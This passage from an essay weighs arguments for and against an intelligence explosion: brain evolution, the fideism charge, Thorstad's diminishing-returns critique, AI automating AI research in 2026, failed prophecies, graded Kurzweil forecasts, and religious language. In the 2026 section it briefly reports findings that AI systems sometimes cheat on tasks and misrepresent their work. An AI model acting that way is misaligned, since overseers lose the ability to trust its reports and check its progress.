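He gets a subtler argument from the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with fewer brain cells. If extra thinking is of little use to the animal, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and use the energy for something else, such as fighting infection. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Improvements in the brain's design must therefore have made extra brain cells more worthwhile. An intelligence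 explosion needs this same pattern, in which one kind of improvement raises the returns on another.

Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and the mathematician John von Neumann, whom some colleagues suspected of belonging to a superior species, did not have an enormous head.

This evidence only weakly supports the conclusion. The fossil record shows that returns held up on the way to human intelligence, but it is little help in predicting what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky calls the short version of his comparison between species "incredibly oversimplified", and he grants that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent prehistory. The slowness of nerves shows that faster minds are possible, but not that an AI could work out how to build much better ones. Yudkowsky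 also points out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when his pile would become self-sustaining, while nobody understands thinking that well. A reader could reasonably conclude that k might exceed 1 for a long stretch, but Yudkowsky's own position, that AI "ought to go FOOM", is much more confident.

### Are believers fideists whatever happens?

In a 2012 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues accused singularitarians of relying on faith, a worse fault than overconfidence. Their paper is the most rigorous version of this charge because it classifies the possible grounds for belief and then tries to show that belief in the Singularity has none of the respectable ones.

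In a 2011 abstract of *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and his coauthors define three positions on beliefs about things that are momentous and unseen. Rationalists say such a belief needs a deductive argument, and the strictest want a proof. Empiricists say it needs direct perception of the thing. Fideists say people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. Nobody has perceived a Singularity, and the paper finds that the deductive arguments for it fail. It concludes that believers are fideists whatever happens in the future, so even the arrival of a superintelligence would not vindicate them.

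The abstract adds that the evidence visible in 2011 counted against the Singularity, since a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of any computing machine" that tries to hold a conversation. Machines now converse better than toddlers. If the toddler's advantage was evidence against the Singularity, the loss of that advantage must be evidence for it, although a machine that can talk is a long way from an intelligence explosion.

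The paper attacks Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. It suggests that human minds may be more powerful than any ordinary computer, like an imaginary machine that can complete infinitely many steps. If so, and if engineers can build only ordinary computers, AI will never reach the human level. The paper does not try to show that minds are like this, and concludes only that Chalmers's premise isn't certain.

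Anissimov answered by defending the premise. He complained of human exceptionalism, but he also offered a positive argument. Most cognitive scientists think that intelligence is a collection of mental routines, and that these routines are algorithms. According to the Church-Turing thesis, any algorithm can run on a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer. So a computer can do what a mind does.

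This is a decent reason to think the premise is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Bringsjord and colleagues had said the premise was uncertain, and it is still uncertain after Anissimov's argument, because his two assumptions are widely accepted but not proved. He needed to say that a premise can be uncertain without being an article of faith. Chalmers's defense is also stronger than Anissimov's. Chalmers argues that even if the brain does something no ordinary computer can do, it does so through natural processes, and engineers might learn to build machines that use those processes. Replying to a related paper of Bringsjord's, he added that mice and Einstein could both be ordinary computers in the technical sense, and there is no reason to suppose Einstein was the best possible one.

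Vinge attacked the standard of proof instead. He wrote that pure rationalism is "not much use outside of mathematics". Scientists do better by combining reasoning with well-chosen experiments, but forecasters of technology can rarely do that because what they want to test doesn't exist yet. They have to work out several scenarios, decide what symptoms each would produce, and watch for those symptoms. He then conceded that some participants might be "somewhat fideistic".

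The reply exposes a flaw in the classification. Astronomers believe that the Sun will run out of fuel in several billion years, a momentous event that they have neither observed nor proved from certain premises. They infer it from physics and from observing other stars. If their inference counts as a good enough argument, a believer in the Singularity may offer an inference too, and the dispute is then about how good it is. If it doesn't count, astronomers are also fideists, and the accusation is no longer a serious criticism.

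But Vinge defends a weaker belief than many advocates hold. People can plan for a scenario without believing it will happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, and scenario planning does not support that certainty. Vinge's reply therefore defends people who think the Singularity is a serious possibility, but not those who are confident it will happen.

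The physicist Michael Nielsen had already shown how someone might assign the Singularity a probability. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) divides the forecast into human-level AI within a century, rapid self-improvement once it exists, and a transformed world as a result. He multiplies the probabilities of these three steps to get the probability of the whole. Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the last from 0.2 to 0.9. The product ranges from 0.002 to about 0.73. For moderate people, he narrows the range to between 0.01 and 0.5.

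Nielsen chose the limits himself, and his result depends heavily on them. Anyone who refuses to go below one in ten on any step will give any three-step story at least one chance in a thousand, even an implausible one. He justifies the limits by arguing that nobody in 2011 understood thought well enough to be surer, which is fair for the first step and harder to judge for the others. Still, someone who puts the Singularity at 10 percent for reasons like these is not believing without evidence.

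The label "fideist" also fits badly because, as LessWrong members argued, singularitarians think they need evidence. In the discussion jfm had started about Stross, one member noticed that Bringsjord had promised to "debunk" the arguments for the Singularity, and began to doubt that Bringsjord knew what a fideist was. Rejecting the label does not refute the broader faith claim, that advocates believe more than their arguments support.

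### Thorstad and the fish

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes that broader claim without mentioning religion. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect it to keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He says that prediction is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

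His most important reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. More intelligent researchers don't escape the problem, because the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen.

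In Yudkowsky's terms, Thorstad is saying that k will fall. Even a slow fall can stop the growth. If d is 10 and k starts at 1.1 but drops by 2 percent each round, the gains begin to shrink after six rounds and the total levels off at about 184.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Chalmers's evidence for his proportionality thesis was mainly that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this evidence "local rather than global" because it comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence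 with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and did not invent the computer.

The objection to Chalmers is a good one, but the figures on chips can be used against Thorstad. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. To keep up that pace, the industry had to multiply its research effort by eighteen. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, the supply of research could in principle have grown three-million-fold to meet an eighteen-fold need. Diminishing returns slow people down because the number of people grows slowly, but they need not stop a process that produces its own researchers.

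An economist's version of this answer appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. One commenter wrote that standard models of economic growth predict runaway growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can replace most labor and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one reason to demand a strong argument, not as decisive, and then finds the available arguments weak. This describes the paper accurately, so much depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

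Thorstad and Yudkowsky both appeal to chess but draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky notes that programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. Thorstad notes that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings. Both are right, and the conflict comes from the scale used to measure skill. On chess's Elo scale, each gain of 400 points multiplies the ratio between a player's expected score and the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. The value of k depends on the scale in the same way. If four machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, each gain is twice the last, but on a scale that counts doublings, the gains are all equal. Nobody has agreed on a scale for intelligence, so neither side can simply read k off a graph.

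Thorstad challenged advocates to find another measure on which AI had improved exponentially. METR has since found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months, which meets the challenge as he stated it. But AI companies were increasing their spending and computing power exponentially over the same years, so the trend does not show that AI would keep improving at that rate through its own research alone.

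### AI research by AI in 2026

When Yudkowsky and Horgan talked in 2016, no AI could do much AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving systems as an "active research priority". Both sides can therefore look at what happens when companies try to build such systems.

AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also report that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI model carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model after a fairly vague instruction. According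 to the same outlet, Anthropic said in June that nobody had yet achieved full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help.

Chan and colleagues also discuss a number, r, that plays much the same part as k. It measures how fast better AI would add research labor relative to how fast research gets harder. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. They cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on the history of three fields of AI research, fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

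This is better evidence than the skulls of *Homo erectus* because it concerns AI research itself, and it directly answers Thorstad's point about fish. But it doesn't rule out the bottlenecks he describes. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues say that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if the tests must grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they must. Some tasks may also resist automation. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution has not reached the level an explosion requires but is probably approaching it. Several of them work for companies that hope to reach that level, though they also warn that the result could be catastrophic.

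In tests, AI has been less impressive at carrying out whole research projects than at writing code. In a study from July 2026, AI agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research, and a second set-up using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways. The researchers called their results early evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They also report that one automated system thought up research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Still, AI that does the engineering well but needs people for the rest is about what Thorstad would expect, and those people remain a bottleneck because they don't get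 faster when the AI does.

Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI, and Google as saying that AI plays a part in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither statement gives a figure for how much faster research has become. Ord uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for any case in which AI helps to build AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report it without being close to an intelligence explosion.

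Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report standard figures, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of AI progress. These figures would track the kind of symptoms Vinge wanted people to watch for. The pace matters more than AI's share of contributions, because AI could write all of a company's code while slower work, such as training runs, kept progress at its old speed.

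## Dates, failed prophecies and the forecasting record

Collecting figures on the pace of AI research would take years, and some critics think nobody needs to wait for them. People have expected a new world many times, and these critics say it has never come. If they are right, the Singularity is probably another mistake of the same kind, however good the arguments for it sound.

### A record of no successes

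The novelist David Brin gave a short history of such hopes in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. For most of history, he wrote, people tried to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behavior or mental discipline. In the twentieth century some turned to knowledge and skill instead. Marxists and Freudians built models of society and the mind, and thought applying them would make people happier. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human animal. In the 1950s enthusiasts for nuclear power promised energy too cheap to meter, and later enthusiasts put their hopes in space colonies and then in encrypting every message on the Internet.

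Brin then wrote that he thought a singularity was very likely anyway, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept." Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, and he believed people would soon need much more sanity and wisdom to survive them. His argument explains why people might want a Singularity without giving any evidence that one will happen. Few believers have so directly supported the critics' claim that people expect a Singularity because they want one.

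The hopes on Brin's list also failed in different ways. Nuclear reactors worked and still supply electricity, but the promise that it would be too cheap to meter failed.

In 2010 a LessWrong contributor called taw turned this kind of history into an explicit argument, using reference class forecasting, also called taking the outside view. The forecaster ignores the details of a case, finds a group of similar past cases (the reference class), and uses their success rate as the estimate. Taw put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said this class was huge and had a success rate of 0 percent. Taw invited other members to find a class in which the Singularity did better, but doubted that they could.

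Even a perfect record of failure does not make the next success impossible. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a hundred failed prophecies and no successes give the next prophecy a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1 percent. The rule assumes that the next case is like the others, which taw's opponents disputed.

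Some of them denied that the record was zero. They said the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world, and some of the people who built it knew what they were doing. Another member suggested the class of things people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines or turning one element into another. Yudkowsky put taw's own skepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also has a success rate of zero. The reply was funny, but someone pointed out that it was a poor argument, because a person can expect enormous changes and still doubt this one.

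Yudkowsky called the game "reference class tennis" and replied by explaining when the outside view works. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Their records predicted better than their plans because they had written many essays, the new one was as similar to those as they were to one another, and the same habits had produced them all. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it.

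There are no past Singularities on which to base a forecast. Taw compared the Singularity to failed prophecies and expected it not to happen. Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry and expected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a comparison, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that cautious forecasters would look foolish. Each of them had a comparison that fitted what they already thought. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

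He was right that taw's conclusion depended mostly on the choice of reference class. But the same objection applies to advocates who cite farming and industry. Those were events, and a fair test of forecasts has to include the people who predicted a new world and were wrong. Even as events, they give modest support for expecting another such change. Two in about 12,000 years is an average of one every 6,000 years, so if they came at random, the chance of another in any given century would be under 2 percent. An advocate who wants a higher figure has to argue that the intervals are shrinking or that AI would cause the next change, and is then no longer relying on the outside view.

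Someone who can't decide between the classes can give some weight to each. To use invented numbers, suppose she is 80 percent confident that the Singularity belongs with the failed prophecies, where its chance is 1 percent, and puts the other 20 percent on a class in which half of all forecasts come true. Her estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 11 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the class she thinks is probably wrong. Taw's argument can therefore justify dismissing the Singularity only if she is almost certain that taw chose the right class.

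### Do the dates fall just before death?

Reference classes work when their cases have the same causes. AI forecasters and prophets of the last days use very different evidence, but they might share a wish to be alive for the event, which ought to push their predicted dates to within their own lifetimes.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought that the hope of escaping death influenced people's forecasts. Some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by moving their minds into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted when this would be possible, and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. But Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

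Kelly retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The point is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly proposed a law that most favorable predictions about future technology fall before that date.

Kelly's own count gives the law little support. Only half of the Singularity predictions that he and a researcher could find, rather than most, put the event before the predictor's death, even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. Kurzweil, for example, was born in 1948, so his predicted date of 2045 falls within a lifespan of 100 years but seventeen years after the end of a lifespan of 80.

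Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on a much larger collection of predictions. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, itself an advocate, had paid for the data. Its researchers found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a predictor gave a range and the median expert's date when a prediction summarized the opinions of several experts.

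For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. They measured the gap between that year and the predicted arrival of AI. If Maes was right, most of the gaps should have been close to zero. Only 12, or 22 percent, were five years or less.

That tested what Maes had noticed, but Kelly's law is looser and requires only that the predicted date come before the predictor's death. Kaj Sotala checked this version too, for Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, assuming that people live to 80. He found that 34 of 65 predictions fell after the predictor's lifetime, as did 27 of 46 when he counted only each person's earliest prediction.

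AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a different check on a later version of the same data. If a wish to be saved shaped people's predictions, older people should predict shorter waits, because a 30-year-old can wait fifty years but a 70-year-old only about ten. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, close to zero.

These results are good evidence that fear of death does not determine when people predict human-level AI will arrive. But AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death. Wishful thinking might be stronger in predictions of uploading or the Singularity, for which AI Impacts cites only Maes's lost data and Kelly's small count. The critics' suspicion is most plausible for those predictions, and there it has been neither proved nor refuted.

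Even a perfect match between the date a forecaster predicts for AI and their expected year of death would leave the motive uncertain. Many people say that AI is about twenty years away, and a 60-year-old who says so is predicting it for about when they can expect to die, whether or not they are thinking about their death.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for this other habit, as 34 of the 95 dated predictions placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A common explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant to be proved wrong during their current career. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their time horizons were distributed much like those of the rest.

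The paper also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not identify the experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently separated the groups using a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, in which one of the labels was "expert authority". Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again, this time by the predictor's field.

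| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The numbers behind these percentages are small. Still, the people trying to build machines with general, humanlike abilities were the most optimistic, and their dates were closer to the futurists' than to those of other AI researchers. They may have known something the others didn't, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that field.

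If forecasters in every decade say "about twenty years", one group will eventually be right by luck. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away may soon look wise, but people who said the same in 1965 were wrong, and their method may have been no worse. This is a weakness in the advocates' record, but it does not show that AI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain about dates, which means taking both earlier and later dates more seriously.

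### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil attached dates to so many predictions that other people can check his record in detail. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, from 1999, describes life in 2009 and 2019. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, himself an advocate, wrote that seven of the predictions for 2009 seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 predictions for 2009, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil said that 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, which together make 94 percent of the total.

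Later that year Kurzweil published a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he identified 147 predictions in the same book for the same year and judged 127 of them correct or essentially correct. This is the source of the famous 86 percent figure, which admirers still use. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026) adds that anyone who has tried the latest AI systems knows his date of 2029 is "on track".

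Rennie gives examples of how Kurzweil graded his own predictions. Kurzweil counted his prediction of eyeglasses that projected images into the wearer's eyes as correct because a few such devices existed and he had never said they would be common. He defended his prediction that people would commonly use translation software for phone calls by citing smartphone apps that came out at the end of 2009. In 2005 he had told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Rennie replies that if Kurzweil meant phones and other small devices would take over some of computers' work, many of those devices were already on sale when he said it.

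Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers went through them in random order and scored each on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, rating 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

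People who discussed the results found problems that affect every score of this kind. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer rated the first prediction false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for roads because he had predicted that most of them wouldn't change. But the volunteers may have been unaware of some new technologies, which would make his score too low.

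Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 predictions about 2019 that Kurzweil had made twenty years earlier. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, assessors rated 12 percent of them true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent false. Some of the worst were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

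Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* (2022) is the harshest assessment. Luu graded the predictions on the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited for the 86 percent figure, and found 7 percent of them accurate.

| Who marked them | What they marked | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
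| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Volunteers from the website | The same statements | 30% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the graders used different lists of predictions and different standards. A high score also does not always mean much. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely for betting against other people's rash predictions. Kurzweil's predictions were specific and often surprising, and Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, though he admitted that this was only his impression. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) called Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

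That seems fair to me. Kurzweil's record is far better than the zero that taw attributed to prophets, so it counts against the failed-prophecy claim. But the way he graded it supports the faith claim, at least as a criticism of him. A forecaster who counts so many misses as hits has little reason to change his method, and Luu found that Kurzweil kept extending exponential curves the same way in book after book.

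One person who had graded Kurzweil's predictions thought that he expected too much change in hardware and biology and did much better on software. In biology, for example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, more than the year they lost by aging. He based this on a gain at the time of almost half a year per year, but Luu puts the actual gain at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

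### The dates in December 2026

Some of the advocates' dates have already passed. Worley's FAQ reported that the most optimistic singularitarians expected a "hard take off", a sudden leap to superintelligence, between 2005 and 2010, but it did not happen. Vinge's thirty-year forecast from 1993 ran out in 2023, though the window he gave that same year stays open until 2030.

Vinge also described the signs that the Singularity was not going to happen. Hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue them. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware progress did slow down, but it continued, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. If the Singularity was coming, Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, and this has begun.

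Kurzweil's next date is 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly said that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". He has also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass for human by then. The bet requires much less than the prediction, since a machine could be excellent at conversation and still be unable to fix a sink.

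AI has made much progress toward the larger claim. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which people can schedule, from progress by insight, which they usually can't. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had then been unsolved for a century and a half. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. In "TheoPhysEval" (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 of the final answers right.

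Ordinary paid work has been harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure and reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the best system still fails on more than half of the projects, and all of them can be done at a computer. Kurzweil's 2029 now looks like a reasonable guess, though a prediction about "everything" is hard to meet.

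If he turns out to be right about human-level AI by 2029, the promises of salvation will become more credible, but by less than admirers may suppose. Suppose someone thinks such AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by then and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of ending death from aging by 2045. She should give the two together a 10 percent chance. When the AI arrives, her estimate doubles to 20 percent, so the promise is still more likely to fail than to succeed. The AI would have removed one obstacle, but the biology, the clinical trials and the question of whether a copied mind is the same person would remain.

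If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would support predictions of doom as much as Kurzweil's forecast. Yudkowsky also predicted that machines would become this capable, but he thinks they may kill everyone. Like the nuclear enthusiasts on Brin's list, Kurzweil could be right about what machines can do and wrong about what they would do for people.

Advocates who give dates make their predictions testable, unlike someone who says only that a better world is coming. Some religious prophets also take the risk of giving a date, as Harold Camping did when he predicted that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011. When nothing visible happened that day, he said that the judgment had been spiritual, and he admitted his error only after the world failed to end in October too. His first response was somewhat like Kurzweil's defense of his prediction that computers would disappear.

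Worley's FAQ left less room for that kind of rescue. It reported that most singularitarians agreed that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. People will know by then whether such a disaster has happened. The FAQ did allow until 2040 for a last resort, in which computers would try out programs until one worked. Kurzweil's 2045 prediction is harder to check. He says that people will multiply their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with machines, but effective intelligence has no unit, and an admirer could defend the prediction in 2045 by counting the computers.

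## Replies that accepted spiritual or religious language

Kurzweil thinks the Singularity will change how long people live and what they live for, subjects religions have always dealt with. Those changes are a larger part of what he has promised than the growth of computing by 2045. Singularity Utopia saw "no logical justification" for comparing the Singularity to religion, but Kurzweil and some other advocates used religious language without embarrassment.

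### "We need a new religion"

The best-known example is Kurzweil's conversation with Bill Gates in the seventh chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Gates agrees with Kurzweil "99 percent" and likes that his ideas are grounded in science, but tells him that his optimism "is almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answers, "Yes, well, we need a new religion." He explains that a main role of religion has been to rationalize death, because until now people could do little else about it.

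Gates asks what the principles of the new religion would be. Kurzweil wants to keep two, respect for human consciousness from traditional religion and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. Gates thinks the religion will need a charismatic leader, but Kurzweil says that is "part of the old model", and they joke about having a charismatic operating system instead. When Gates asks whether the religion has a God, Kurzweil replies, "Not yet, but there will be." He expects the universe to wake up and become conscious, which he says is about as close to God as he can imagine.

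Kurzweil chose to print this remark, so it wasn't unguarded, but it may not be an exact record. He thanks Gates for permission to include the dialogue and for ideas that went into it, and the speakers in the book's other dialogues include Charles Darwin, Sigmund Freud and a woman from 2104. The conversation is therefore a better guide to Kurzweil's views than to Gates's.

Kurzweil's answer is also a strange response to what Gates said. Gates did not dispute the science. He thought Kurzweil was more hopeful than the science warranted, which is a mild version of the faith claim. Kurzweil could have argued that the evidence justified his optimism, but instead he took up the word "religious" and talked about the purpose of religion. By the end, the two men were discussing whether a machine's consciousness would be like a person's, and neither had returned to whether the optimism was justified.

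A few pages earlier, Kurzweil had seemed to reject the idea. He agreed with Max More, a philosopher who helped found Extropianism, that the last thing people need is another dogma, and added that they don't need another cult either. He called his own reflections a personal philosophy and "not a proposal for a new doctrine". They include the beliefs that death is a tragedy, that traditional religion makes excuses for it, and that the purpose of the universe is to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge. It is hard to say how this philosophy differs from a creed, except that no one else is required to accept it.

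Kurzweil's upbringing helps explain how he could say both things. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, wanted him to have a less provincial religious education, so he got it in a Unitarian church. The children spent six months on each religion, studying it, going to its services and talking with its leaders. He writes that the religion he was really raised with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". His grandfather once handled some of Leonardo da Vinci's manuscripts and described it as if he had touched the work of God. To someone brought up like this, a religion does not have to involve believing things without evidence, as it does for most people who joke about the Rapture.

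Kurzweil was already using spiritual language in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects some of the passages. In them, Kurzweil predicts that machines will say they have spiritual experiences, that people will believe them, and that the machines will go to "real and virtual houses of worship" to meditate and pray. He expects scientists to learn what happens in the brain during a spiritual experience, so that people can have one whenever they like and make it stronger.

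Kurzweil uses spiritual language very broadly. In his 1999 book, simply being conscious counts as spiritual. In his 2005 book, to transcend something is to go beyond it, and strokes on a canvas "transcend the material stuff" when a painter arranges them into art. Because his definition is so broad, a critic proves little by finding the word "transcendence" in one of his chapters.

Kurzweil's God is also very different from the God of the Rapture. In a set of questions and answers published for the 2005 book, he qualifies what he had told Lanier by saying that evolution keeps approaching the infinite qualities people attribute to God but never reaches them. The conscious universe he described to Gates would be finite. He cites an estimate that a computer made from the whole universe could perform about 10^90 calculations per second. This universe would not have created anything before it became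 conscious, and it would exist only because people had started building it. When the same interviewer asks whether he is trying to play God, Kurzweil replies that he is "trying to play a human."

### What the belief is about and what it rests on

In 2011 Kurzweil seemed to take all this back. When he came to San Francisco to promote the Singularity, a newspaper columnist asked him about its resemblance to religion. According to *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*, he replied by email that any such comparison was "incorrect". He wrote that religions came from pre-scientific times and were "based on faith and not science", while his own thesis rested on "a detailed scientific analysis of the history of technology".

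In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that being a singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He added that thinking about trends in technology leads to new views on matters that religions have tried to address, such as mortality and the purpose of life. This removes most of the contradiction, because he separated the subject of a belief from the grounds for it. A doctor who tells a patient that she will probably live another five years is talking about death, but the estimate comes from survival records. People can also hold beliefs on faith about subjects of no religious interest, such as their football team's chances next season.

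Kurzweil can say without contradicting himself that the Singularity has religious subject matter but not religious grounds. He was talking about the subject matter when he told Gates that people need a new religion, and about the grounds when he wrote to the columnist. Rejecting "any comparison" would contradict his earlier answer to Gilder, in which he accepted apparent similarities, but that phrase is the columnist's, and the words quoted from the email are all about faith and science.

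However, the email makes the denial too easy by defining religion as something based on faith. By that definition, the new religion Kurzweil wanted in 2005 would not be a religion. Many religious thinkers would also reject the definition. Bringsjord and his coauthors, who called singularitarians fideists, pointed out that believers such as Descartes and Leibniz thought fideism irrational even in religion. Both men offered arguments for God's existence. Calling a belief scientific or religious therefore doesn't show how well supported it is, and Kurzweil's beliefs have to be checked one at a time.

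| What Kurzweil says | Subject | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar will keep growing exponentially | Technology | A measured trend, though a slower one than he expected |
| People will be able to live as long as they want | Death | Falling costs in biology, plus a judgment about what medicine will achieve |
| Death is a tragedy | Death | A value judgment, which no trend could prove or refute |
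| The purpose of the universe is greater intelligence and knowledge | Purpose | An interpretation of evolution |
| The universe will wake up | God | A forecast about computing, plus an assumption about consciousness |

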